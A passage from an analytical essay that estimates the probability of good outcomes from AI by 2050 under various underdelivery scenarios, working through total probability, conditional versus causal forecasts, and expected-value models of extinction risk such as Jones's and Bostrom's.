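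Defenders would get the same cheap tools, and a stall would also give them time they now lack to catch up, because the threat would have stopped changing. Banks could learn what AI-generated fraud looks like and keep using the same defences. Surveillance seems harder to undo, because the government that benefits from it also decides whether to limit it. A stall therefore probably helps against fraud in the long run, but it offers much less protection to people whose government has already begun to use AI against them.

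Disappointing AI would also leave some problems unsolved. The World Bank expects global productivity growth to keep falling without a major technological change, and American government debt already exceeds a year's GDP. Investors, and perhaps some governments, have been counting on AI to help. If it doesn't, people in 2050 could be worse off than they hoped, and in some countries worse off than today. But compared with a world without further AI, a problem that AI fails to solve counts as a harm only if people neglected other solutions because they expected AI to solve it, for example by putting off pension reform or cutting ordinary medical research.

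### Dangers unrelated to AI

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human goals. That leaves about 1 in 15, or nearly 7 percent, for everything else. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30. He gave nuclear war and climate change only about 1 in 1,000 each, because he thought humanity would probably survive and recover from either.

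The medians of LEAP's newer expert forecasts imply roughly a 5 percent chance that a catastrophe unrelated to AI will kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100. This is similar to Ord's estimate for non-AI existential catastrophe, but a death toll of that size is much easier to reach, so the LEAP experts are in effect less worried than he is. Both estimates put the risk at several percent even if AI poses no danger.

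Those dangers count fully against a good outcome if "good" means free of catastrophe from any cause, or better than today. If it means better than a future without further AI, they matter only if disappointing AI changes them, which it could do for better or worse. Strong AI might have produced vaccines faster in a pandemic, but it might also have helped someone design the pathogen. A deep recession could make governments more aggressive or leave them with less money for disease control. These effects are speculative and don't clearly favour one side, so other dangers are a poor reason to move the estimate much.

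### More time

Weaker AI's biggest advantage is that the worst outcomes are less likely. A system that can't plan better than people has little chance of taking power from them. LEAP estimates a 1 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow, so whether the outcome is good could depend on many moderate gains.

Slower progress would also give researchers time to learn how to inspect and control existing systems. Legislatures and courts could write rules after some experience with the technology, and schools and employers could adapt before the next change. The extra time only helps if people use it. Much safety research takes place inside AI companies, and a company running out of money may cut that research before it cuts spending on sales. Public concern may also fade if the danger seems to have gone away, leaving governments little reason to prepare for it.

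Deliberate restraint differs because people choose the pause and can attach conditions to it. *Data Center Moratoria Have A Lot To Recommend Them*, a post on Bernstein's blog econjared, supports pausing data centre construction for less than a year, perhaps six months, arguing that this would give voters a say and bring spending closer to revenue. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, warned in October that any such moratorium would lead to a recession (Faridi 2026, *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Warns That Halting AI Data Center Construction Could Trigger*). BlackRock has invested in the boom, and Furman's estimate contradicts Fink's claim, at least for a short pause. But a pause in construction does little for safety unless somebody uses the time to improve the models or the rules.

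### Whether the disappointment would last

AI has disappointed people badly at least twice before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI researchers had achieved little of what they had promised, and British support for AI research shrank. American military funding also fell in the 1970s. This first "AI winter" ended around 1980, when companies began to buy expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists.

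The second winter began in the late 1980s. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed in situations their rules didn't cover, and in 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed. The field's funding and reputation recovered only gradually. But researchers kept working on neural networks through much of this period, and in 2012 one won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The current boom grew out of that result.

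The first AI winter ended in well under ten years and the second within about 25, though two cases can't establish a rule. If AI underdelivers by the end of 2030, it could still recover in the 20 years before 2050. AI would also enter a new winter in a much stronger position, because hundreds of millions of people already use it, while the expert systems of the 1980s had a few corporate customers. But the industry's bills are now so large that researchers might struggle to raise money for expensive experiments for a long time after a crash.

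A forecast for 2050 therefore has to include futures in which powerful AI arrives late. Those futures bring back some of the large benefits and some of the danger. Whether the delay makes them safer depends on what people do in the meantime. The AI winters offer little guidance on this, because AI in 1975 or 1990 wasn't dangerous enough for anyone to need the extra time.

### Silver's chart

Nate Silver's *On the Edge* charts how good or bad AI's effects might be at different levels of the Technological Richter Scale. At level 10, a technology that begins a new epoch, the chart shows very good and very bad results as equally likely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the chart in 2024 with his own estimates.

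If AI stopped at level 7, the level of credit cards and social media, he thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that it would be at least substantially good. At level 8, the level of cars and the internet, he thought the chart was too pessimistic and gave the most positive category over 70 percent. His main worry was that AI might enable a highly disruptive technology that nobody could defend against. He found level 9 hard to imagine, because AI that powerful would probably go on to level 10. At level 10 he thought the odds were against humanity, because competition would push people to hand more and more control to AI systems, even if those systems did what their owners wanted.

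On these estimates, underdelivery is good news for anyone who mainly wants to avoid a bad outcome. Mowshowitz also notes that most serious arguments for expecting AI to turn out fine are arguments that it won't reach level 10. Someone who is optimistic for that reason should become less so on learning that AI will exceed expectations.

The 90 percent estimate is one person's judgement, and it looks too high for level 7. Silver puts social media near the top of that level, and many people doubt that social media has done more good than harm. Mowshowitz also wrote before the boom had absorbed a trillion dollars, and he considers what AI does at each level, not the cost of a crash on the way there. His ordering of the levels seems more reliable than his exact numbers. The larger AI's impact, the more the outcome depends on avoiding disaster rather than on whether ordinary benefits exceed ordinary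 harms.

### A range for each kind of underdelivery

The estimates below are for the middle target. They give the chance that people worldwide will be better off in 2050 than they would have been without further AI, counting income, health, freedom and reported satisfaction. The comparison world also has no crash, so any harm from a crash counts against AI. A tie counts as not better. All the ranges are judgements, not survey results.

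| Kind of underdelivery by about 2030 | P(better on balance in 2050) | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | 60–75% | Small benefits and small harms, so the sign is uncertain |
| Slow spread | 55–70% | Whether AI replaces workers without raising output |
| Investor losses | 65–80% | Cheap, capable AI for users, against a possible recession |
| Restraint | 55–80% | Who restrains AI, why, and who keeps access |
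| Delay | 60–70% | Whether powerful AI arrives before 2050 |

The range for a stall starts at 100 percent and subtracts the chance of each way AI could fail to leave people better off. There might be a 10 to 15 percent chance of lasting damage from a bust and its layoffs, and another 10 to 15 percent chance that fraud, surveillance and weaker relationships outweigh the benefits. A late restart that ends in disaster or permanent loss of control accounts for 2 to 5 percent, and a tie between benefits and harms accounts for about 5. That leaves a 60 to 73 percent chance of a good outcome. Mowshowitz's estimate is much higher, at 90 percent, mostly because he left out the crash and judged level 7 more favorably.

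Slow spread covers two different futures. If people simply use AI less than expected, both the benefits and the harms come later, and a 70 to 80 percent chance of a good outcome seems reasonable. If they use it heavily but produce little more, so-so automation becomes the central problem, and 45 to 65 percent is more realistic. If the second future is twice as likely as the first, the overall chance is about 53 to 70 percent.

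Investor losses have the highest lower limit because the technology may still work well. A bust could do lasting economic damage, but growth from capable AI has over 20 years to make up for it. The deductions are 5 to 10 percent for that damage, 10 to 15 for everyday harms, and 5 to 10 for catastrophe or a permanent loss of freedom. The last deduction is larger than for a stall because AI could still become dangerous after share prices fall.

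Restraint gets the widest range because the word covers policies with very different effects. Delaying a model until its developer can control it, then letting the public use it, may lead to a better outcome than any other path. But if a government keeps the best models for itself and its allies, it removes most of the public benefit and adds to its own power.

Delay is so likely that the chance of a good outcome given delay can't differ much from the overall chance. Suppose powerful AI arrives by 2050 in 40 percent of the delayed futures. A reasonable chance of a good outcome in those futures is 50 to 60 percent, which takes the 50 percent that AI researchers gave in 2022 and adds up to 10 points for the extra time to prepare. In the other 60 percent, where AI remains useful but more limited, 65 to 80 percent fits the estimates above. The weighted average is a 59 to 72 percent chance of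 a good outcome.

The probabilities for the other two targets are very different. After a stall, the chance of avoiding an AI-related global catastrophe until 2050 is about 99 percent, in line with LEAP's figure for slow progress. If AI disappoints only investors, the chance is probably nearer 98 percent, since capabilities could keep growing. An extremely good outcome by 2050 has at most a 5 percent chance after a stall, because progress would have to restart and then produce large benefits quickly. If investors lose money while the technology keeps improving, a 10 to 15 percent chance seems reasonable.

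## Combining the estimates into one probability

The chance that AI leaves people better off differs between futures such as a stall, a share crash and a ten-year delay. Getting one number means combining the estimate for each future with the chance that it happens. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from using incompatible inputs.

### The law of total probability

Suppose we sort all possible futures into groups so that each future belongs to exactly one group. The law of total probability gives the overall probability of a good outcome. We multiply each group's probability by the probability of a good outcome within that group, then add up the results. For three groups A, B and C:

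P(good) = P(A) × P(good | A) + P(B) × P(good | B) + P(C) × P(good | C)

The overall probability is a weighted average of the conditional ones, so it must lie somewhere between the lowest and the highest of them.

The groups used here are levels on the Technological Richter Scale, which don't overlap. The five kinds of underdelivery wouldn't work as groups because a stall and heavy investor losses could happen in the same future, which the formula would then count twice. The LEAP experts' average answers for AI's impact by 2040 give weights of 0.30 for level 7 or below, 0.35 for level 8, and 0.35 for levels 9 and 10 together. In the calculations below, underdelivery means level 7 or below by 2040, so AI matters no more than social media.

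### A worked example

The conditional probabilities in this table are illustrative. Readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

| Target | Level 7 or below (weight 0.30) | Level 8 (weight 0.35) | Levels 9–10 (weight 0.35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 94% |
| Better on balance | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 65% |
| Extremely good | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 22% |

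For the middle target, the probability is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.18 + 0.2625 + 0.21 = 0.6525, or about 65 percent.

The catastrophe inputs follow the LEAP experts' median forecasts for 2100. Level 7 or below uses their forecast for slow AI progress, level 8 uses their forecast with no assumption about AI, and levels 9 and 10 use their forecast for rapid progress. The other two targets refer to 2050, and using the experts' 2050 medians for catastrophe as well would give a total of 97 percent.

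For the middle target, the 0.60 at level 7 or below is toward the cautious end of the ranges for a stall and for slow spread. The 0.75 at level 8 is close to Mowshowitz's estimate. The 0.60 for levels 9 and 10 combines two quite different situations. For example, it could be the rough average of 0.70 at level 9 and 0.38 at level 10, with level 9 given twice the weight because the experts think it is about twice as likely.

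The 0.45 probability of an extremely good outcome at levels 9 and 10 is generous. In 2022, AI researchers gave such an outcome an average probability of 0.24, assuming that machines eventually outperform people at every task. Using their figure would lower the total from 22 to 14 percent.

The choice of forecasters makes less difference. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave 34 percent to level 8, 23 percent to level 9 and 8.5 percent to level 10. With their weights, the totals are 94, 65 and 20 percent.

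### If AI underdelivers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the standard rule after learning something for certain is to set the new probability of any claim to its old conditional probability given what was learned. Someone who learns that AI has underdelivered can therefore read the answers from the column for level 7 or below. The chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe rises from 94 to 98 percent, the chance that people are better off falls from 65 to 60 percent, and the chance of an extremely good outcome falls from 22 to 2 percent.

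The middle figure changes so little because it is highest at level 8 and lower on both sides. Weak AI may do too little good to outweigh its everyday harms and a crash, while very powerful AI brings a larger risk of disaster.

Whether the middle figure falls depends on how the most powerful AI would turn out. With the other inputs unchanged, underdelivery is bad news if AI at levels 9 and 10 has more than a 45 percent chance of leaving people better off, and good news if the chance is lower. At 45 percent, the average for the two higher groups is 60 percent, the same as for level 7 or below. An optimist and a pessimist about powerful AI could therefore react in opposite ways to the news that AI has fallen short, even if they agree about weak AI.

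The chance of a better future given underdelivery also depends on how much people expected. If level 8 counts as a disappointment too, that chance is (0.18 + 0.2625) ÷ 0.65, or 68 percent. This is slightly above the overall 65 percent, so learning that AI had underdelivered would be a reason for a little more optimism.

### How much of the number survives

Someone who hears that the probability of a good outcome is 65 percent might ask how much of that remains if AI underdelivers. They could be asking for P(good | underdelivery), which is 60 percent. People usually want this number, because they are imagining that the disappointment has happened.

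They could also mean P(good and underdelivery), the probability that AI disappoints and people are better off anyway. This is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percent. Futures with weak AI contribute these 18 points to the 65 percent total, and futures where AI reaches level 8 or higher contribute the other 47. It would be a mistake to tell the listener that the chance of a good outcome drops to 18 percent if AI underdelivers. That chance is 60 percent, and the 18 percent is lower because underdelivery itself has only a 30 percent chance of happening.

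Or the listener may want to update the total after bad news about AI, without being sure that AI will underdeliver. Suppose the news raises the probability of underdelivery from 0.30 to 0.60 and leaves 0.20 for each of the other two groups. The total for the middle target becomes 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.63.

| Target | Original total | Given underdelivery | Good outcome and underdelivery | New total if underdelivery is 60% likely |
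|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | 94% | 98% | 29% | 96% |
| Better on balance | 65% | 60% | 18% | 63% |
| Extremely good | 22% | 2% | 0.6% | 13% |

### How far the news should move the total

Raising the probability that AI underdelivers from 30 to 60 percent takes strong evidence. A probability of 30 percent means odds of 3 to 7, and 60 percent means odds of 6 to 4, which are 3.5 times as high. The evidence would therefore have to be 3.5 times as likely in futures where AI underdelivers as in futures where it doesn't.

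The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 looks like much weaker evidence than that, since investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds. If such a fall is 1.5 times as likely when AI underdelivers as when it doesn't, which is a guess, the probability of underdelivery rises from 30 to 39 percent. The totals become 95, 65 and 19 percent, and two of the three hardly change.

Updating the total this way changes the weights but assumes that the conditional probabilities stay the same, an assumption philosophers call rigidity. The method is named after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it for uncertain evidence. Rigidity would be reasonable if the only news were that researchers had run into a technical limit. But a crash makes underdelivery more likely and may also make it more harmful, by causing a recession. If the chance of a better future given underdelivery fell from 60 to 50 percent as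 the weight on underdelivery doubled, the new total would be 57 percent instead of 63.

Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, warns that even when the rigidity condition holds, some sequences of uncertain but non-misleading observations can predictably lead a person who uses the method astray. Someone who follows AI news closely would do well to re-estimate from scratch now and then, instead of adjusting their last estimate after every headline.

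### Checking someone else's numbers

The same formula can show what a person's estimates imply about the futures they haven't mentioned. Suppose someone gives a good outcome a 70 percent chance overall, thinks AI is 30 percent likely to underdeliver, and gives a good outcome a 50 percent chance if it does. To be consistent, they must give a good outcome about a 79 percent chance if AI doesn't underdeliver.

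1. Futures with both underdelivery and a good outcome have a probability of 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15.
2. That leaves 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 for good outcomes without underdelivery.
3. AI avoids underdelivery with probability 0.70, so the chance of a good outcome in those futures is 0.55 ÷ 0.70, or about 79 percent.

The next step is to ask the person whether 79 percent sounds right for AI that meets expectations. If they would have said 60, they have to change at least one of their numbers.

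Some combinations of estimates are impossible. If AI has a 30 percent chance of underdelivering and a 50 percent chance of a good outcome when it does, there is a 15 percent chance that it underdelivers and the outcome isn't good. The overall probability of a good outcome therefore can't exceed 85 percent. An overall estimate of 90 percent would require a 107 percent chance of a good outcome if AI doesn't underdeliver.

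Other combinations are possible but commit people to more than they probably realise. Someone might say that a good outcome is 70 percent likely, that AI is 30 percent likely to underdeliver, and that a good outcome is impossible if it does. That leaves a 70 percent chance that AI delivers, so the estimates imply that a good outcome is certain if it does, which hardly anyone believes.

In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight (2022) applied the same arithmetic to play-money prices on whether a nuclear weapon would be launched in combat that year. The prices implied a 6 percent chance of a launch, a 5 percent chance of a NATO no-fly zone in Ukraine, and an 18 percent chance of a launch if NATO declared the zone. Nobody had traded on the chance of a launch if NATO did not declare the zone, but it can be calculated from the other three prices. The probability of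 both a no-fly zone and a launch was 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009, which left 0.06 − 0.009 = 0.051 for a launch without a zone. Dividing that by 0.95, the probability of no zone, gives 5.4 percent.

A check like this can only find contradictions. A person whose numbers fit together perfectly may still be badly wrong about AI.

### Which input matters most

Changing a conditional probability by 10 points changes the total by 3 or 3.5 points, depending on its weight, so by that measure the inputs matter about equally. But people are much less sure of some inputs than others, so it is more useful to vary each one across a plausible range and see how much the total changes. The ranges below are judgements. When the chance of underdelivery changes, levels 8 and 9–10 split the remaining probability equally.

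| Input | No AI catastrophe | Better on balance | Extremely good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the target at level 7 or below | 0.96 to 0.99 moves the total 1 point | 0.50 to 0.75 moves it 8 points | 0 to 0.05 moves it 2 points |
| Chance at level 8 | 0.90 to 0.98: 3 points | 0.60 to 0.85: 9 points | 0.05 to 0.30: 9 points |
| Chance at levels 9–10 | 0.75 to 0.98: 8 points | 0.35 to 0.80: 16 points | 0.20 to 0.65: 16 points |
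| Chance of underdelivery, from 0.15 to 0.60 | 2 points | 3 points | 13 points |

For all three targets, the most important input is how things go if AI becomes extremely powerful. The chance that AI underdelivers matters a lot only when estimating the probability of an extremely good outcome. When estimating whether people will be better off, getting that chance wrong by a factor of four makes the answer only 3 points less accurate, so a day spent thinking about levels 9 and 10 would improve the estimate more than a month spent studying AI share prices.

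The total is 48 percent if every conditional probability for the middle target is at the bottom of its range, and 80 percent if every one is at the top. A person who distrusts single numbers can report that range instead. It excludes both near-certain doom and near-certain success, but only for someone who accepts the input ranges. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, wouldn't accept 0.35 as the lowest reasonable chance at level 10.

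### Mistakes with the inputs

The headline 65 percent chance of a good outcome already includes the futures where AI disappoints. Multiplying it by a 70 percent chance that AI delivers is the most tempting shortcut, but it treats all of those futures as failures and lowers the estimate to 46 percent. The result would be even stranger for the catastrophe target, where the chance of avoiding disaster would drop from 94 to 66 percent because AI might turn out to be weak.

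When AI falls short of expectations, the probability that it does more good than harm changes only if the shortfall affects benefits and harms differently. Suppose AI would have produced 10 units of benefit and 6 of harm. If both are halved, the balance falls from +4 to +2 but stays positive. The expected value does fall, so the size of the gain needs its own estimate.

Changing the target midway is harder to notice. People tend to ask whether anything terrible happens when they picture weak AI, but whether the result is wonderful when they picture powerful AI. Someone who did this with the worked example might use 0.98 for level 7 or below, 0.75 for level 8 and 0.45 for levels 9 and 10. The total would be 71 percent, which looks reasonable but isn't the probability of any one outcome, because the estimates use different definitions of "good."

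Neutral outcomes can also be miscounted as good or bad. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, counting the 18 percent for neutral outcomes as good would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 68 percent. This error grows as AI becomes more likely to fall short of expectations, since weak AI is the most likely to leave things roughly as they were. If there is a 65 percent chance that people are better off, the chance that they are worse off is less than 35 percent, because the remaining 35 percent includes outcomes where they are neither better nor worse off.

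The worked example partly makes the mistake of mixing scales. Its weights are for AI's impact by 2040, but its catastrophe inputs come from forecasts that assume a level of capability by the end of 2030. AI could be extremely capable in 2030 and still have only a level 7 impact in 2040 if laws or habits kept people from using it. If that were true of a fifth of the level 7 futures, and those carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 2 percent, the average risk at level 7 would be 3.6 percent. The total would fall by only about half a percentage point, but the mismatch could matter a great deal for someone who expects capable AI to spread very slowly.

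Using LEAP's scenario figures as the weights would be worse, because the panelists were predicting how a future panel would vote. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal shows how far such a prediction can be from a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. The expert also thinks there is a 90 percent chance that most panelists will recognise rapid progress if it happens, and a 20 percent chance that they will report it by mistake if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36 percent, compared with the expert's own 23 percent. If the question asks for the share of panelists instead, the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. In a similar example, titotal gets about 35 percent when the rule penalises squared errors and 20 percent when it penalises absolute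 errors.

### Medians and averages of several people

Dividing one median by another can also give a badly wrong answer. Suppose three experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1, 5 and 10 percent, and the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 2, 50 and 20 percent. The medians are 5 and 20 percent, and dividing them suggests that AI accounts for a quarter of the risk. But the experts' own ratios are 50, 10 and 50 percent, so the median expert attributes half of the risk to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by computing each respondent's ratio before taking the median. Its result for rapid progress, 67 percent, happens to match 10 divided by 15.

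Averaging people's inputs causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose Ann thinks AI is 10 percent likely to underdeliver and Ben thinks it is 50 percent likely to. Both put the chance of a good outcome at 50 percent if AI underdelivers. If it delivers, Ann puts that chance at 90 percent and Ben at 30. Ann's overall probability of a good outcome is then 86 percent and Ben's is 40, for an average of 63. Averaging their inputs first and then applying the formula gives 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 57 percent. The second method ignores the link between Ann's optimism about AI's power and her optimism about its results.

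The LEAP weights have this weakness because they are averages over people who disagree. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in their experts' forecasts to disagreement between people, and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. In spring 2026, only 53 percent of the experts who had also answered nine months earlier considered level 8 the most likely. Averaged weights are a reasonable starting point for readers with no view of their own. Readers who have a view would do better to use their own weights with their own conditional probabilities, because someone else's forecast of AI's power may rest on assumptions that contradict the reader's forecast of its effects.

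### Conditional forecasts and causes

The median LEAP expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. These forecasts alone don't show that slowing AI down would remove four fifths of the risk, because futures with slow progress may differ from futures with rapid progress in other ways that affect the risk.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the great powers race each other in half of all futures and cooperate in the other half. If they race, rapid progress is 80 percent likely and catastrophe is 8 percent likely. If they cooperate, those probabilities are 20 percent and 1 percent. The speed of progress itself has no effect on the risk.

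- Among futures with rapid progress, 80 percent involve racing, so the risk is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6 percent.
- Among futures with slow progress, 20 percent involve racing, so the risk is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 percent.

In this example, catastrophe is almost three times as likely under rapid progress, yet slowing AI down without ending the race would not make it any less likely. In reality, the speed of progress surely has some effect on the danger, since faster change leaves less time to prepare. The example shows only that we can't learn the size of that effect from a conditional forecast.

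Dynomight makes the same point with vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less, and randomised trials suggest taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all. Statisticians write P(A | B) for the chance of A when we observe B, and P(A | do(B)) for the chance of A when somebody causes B. LEAP's forecasts are of the first kind, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI needs the second.

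The outcome can also cause the condition. A board may dismiss a chief executive because the share price fell, so a low price after a dismissal doesn't prove that the dismissal was a mistake. Asking about a date well after the condition mostly removes this problem. LEAP's forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are of this kind, since they assume a rate of progress only up to 2030. The problem is more likely to affect the forecasts of catastrophe by 2030, because a disaster in 2028 might itself halt AI development and put that future in the slow-progress group.

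The Technological Richter Scale has a stronger version of this problem, because it counts harm as impact. If AI killed a tenth of humanity in 2035, nobody would rate its impact at level 7 in 2040. The level 7 group therefore excludes AI catastrophes before 2040, and part of its high safety score comes from how the groups are defined rather than from weak AI being safer.

The Forecasting Research Institute words its claims about rapid progress more carefully in some places than in others. In its summary of major risks, it describes the scenarios as a way to "partially identify" the extra danger from rapid progress. In a heading in its summary of the benefits, it claims that rapid progress "would increase" American life expectancy by almost 16 years. Rapid progress can't account for all of those years, because the experts expect six of them even if progress is slow. The remaining ten are the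 difference between two kinds of future, and rapid progress may not cause all of that difference.

The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using conditional prediction markets to choose policies, thinks critics exaggerate the gap between conditional and causal estimates. In *Decision Selection Bias* he argues that the two differ only when the people deciding use information that isn't in the market price. He constructs a case in which a company should replace its chief executive but market prices wrongly indicate that it shouldn't, though the distortion is small in most of the other cases he tries. He would let insiders trade, announce exactly when the decision will be made, and, to give traders an unbiased comparison, reject perhaps 5 percent of otherwise successful proposals at random.

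Those remedies suit a single decision by an identifiable group. The speed of AI progress results from thousands of decisions and from technical facts that nobody knows yet, and no one can assign it at random. Dynomight's warning therefore applies strongly to forecasts about AI, even if Hanson is right about company boards. Dynomight recommends treating conditional forecasts like any other observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically.

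Which probability someone needs depends on why they are asking. A person who wants to know what to expect after AI disappoints can use the ordinary probability of a good outcome given underdelivery, whatever caused it. A person deciding whether to slow AI down needs a causal model, which is an account of what affects what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* describes such models as able to predict the effects of interventions. Even a rough model would separate the reasons for slow progress. If a war cuts off the supply of advanced chips, AI will underdeliver and many people will be worse off than today, but mostly because of the war. The possibility of such a war lowers the probability of a good outcome given underdelivery, but it isn't a reason to oppose a treaty that slows AI down in peacetime.

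## Deciding whether the benefits outweigh the risks

Someone can estimate a 65 percent chance that AI will leave people better off and still not know whether to welcome it. That probability doesn't measure how much better or worse off people would be, or whether they could recover from a bad result.

In the worked example, the inputs for the most powerful AI were a 60 percent chance that people are better off, including a 45 percent chance of an extremely good outcome, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose an extremely good outcome is worth 100 units of welfare, a moderately good one is worth 20, and the other 30 percent of futures, which are neutral or moderately bad, average −20. Together, these outcomes add 0.45 × 100 + 0.15 × 20 − 0.30 × 20 = 42 units to the expected value. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe cancels that if a catastrophe is worth −420 units. Anyone who thinks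 a catastrophe is more than 4.2 times as bad as an extremely good outcome is good should refuse the gamble, even though it would probably turn out well.

A gamble that will probably fail can also be worth taking if the loss from failure is small. A drug programme that costs 1 unit and has a 5 percent chance of producing a cure worth 50 units has an expected value of 0.05 × 50 − 1 = 1.5 units, even though 19 out of 20 such programmes produce nothing.

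The harm from extinction or a permanent dictatorship includes the loss of every later chance to do better, whereas people can still try something else after a drug programme fails. Irreversibility also gives waiting some value, because people who don't build a dangerous system this year can still build it next year, when they know more.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. In his simplest model, consumption per person grows at a rate g while AI is in use, and each year of use carries a probability δ of ending humanity. After T years of use, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀ × e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). A planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses T.

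Utility, written u(c), is the welfare a person gets from a year of life at consumption c, with death counting as zero. The planner wants the largest possible value of e^(−δT) × u(c). One more year of AI has an expected cost of δ × u(c), the welfare lost to extinction. It brings a gain of g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one extra unit of consumption. The planner should therefore continue as long as

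δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. If AI makes the economy grow 10 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk at the start is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent a year. The planner should switch AI off immediately if the risk is 2 percent, but continue until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10 if the risk is 1 percent.

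How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses the function u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ is 1. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses value faster, and the constant ū makes life better than death. With today's consumption set to 1, the two main cases are:

- If γ is 1, v(c) = 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, which makes people about 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years of 10 percent growth, and the chance of extinction along the way is 33 percent.
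- If γ is 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c and v(c) = 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when people are only 57 percent richer. That takes four and a half years, and the chance of extinction is 4 percent.

The answers differ so much because, when γ is 2, welfare is 6 today and can never go above 7, so even infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk of extinction, δ, at the moment of adoption. The planner accepts this risk if (1 − δ) × welfare with AI is greater than welfare without AI. The table shows the largest acceptable δ, assuming that without AI the economy would grow by 2 percent a year and people would live to 100. In the columns with longer lives, AI also halves the yearly risk of death, so that people live to 200.

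| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01, almost logarithmic | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives raise the limits so much because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. A person who avoids an ordinary death gains more life, which is also what extinction would take away.

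The acceptable risk can rise or fall as the planner gives later generations more weight. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls toward zero, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the risk of death, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. Most people would accept far less risk than this utilitarian calculation allows.

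Jones finds the logarithmic case unappealing because it justifies any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. The rows for γ of 2 and 3 seem more credible, but their high limits require people to live to 200. LEAP's experts expect Americans to live about ten years longer by 2100 under rapid progress than under slow progress. With γ at 2, growth of 5 percent and ten extra years of life, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 8 percent. That is close to the 10 percent chance the experts give to an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, though their figure includes many catastrophes that most people would survive.

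The model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. People who think extinction is worse than that should set lower limits on risk. People who consume less have less to lose, so they should accept more risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v(c) of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of 4 percent for 10 percent growth, compared with 1.7 percent for the average American.

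### The interests of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so he doesn't regard a world without superintelligence as safe. He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the condition is (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to 33 percent.

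Most of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about when to launch, and its 97 percent figure isn't a recommendation. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. In the paper's model, if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about 8 months when the risk starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years when it starts at 50 percent.

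These delays depend heavily on how much is lost in each year of waiting. The general rule is to wait as long as the yearly fall in risk is larger than the yearly loss from waiting. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier paper that Bostrom cites, applies this rule to humanity's survival. The first row below is Bostrom's result, and the others use different yearly losses in the same kind of calculation. In all three rows, the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

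| What a year of waiting costs | Yearly loss | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive, if each has a constant risk of death and 40 years left on average | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| Lives of people now alive, at today's worldwide death rate | 0.75% | About 11 years | 6% |
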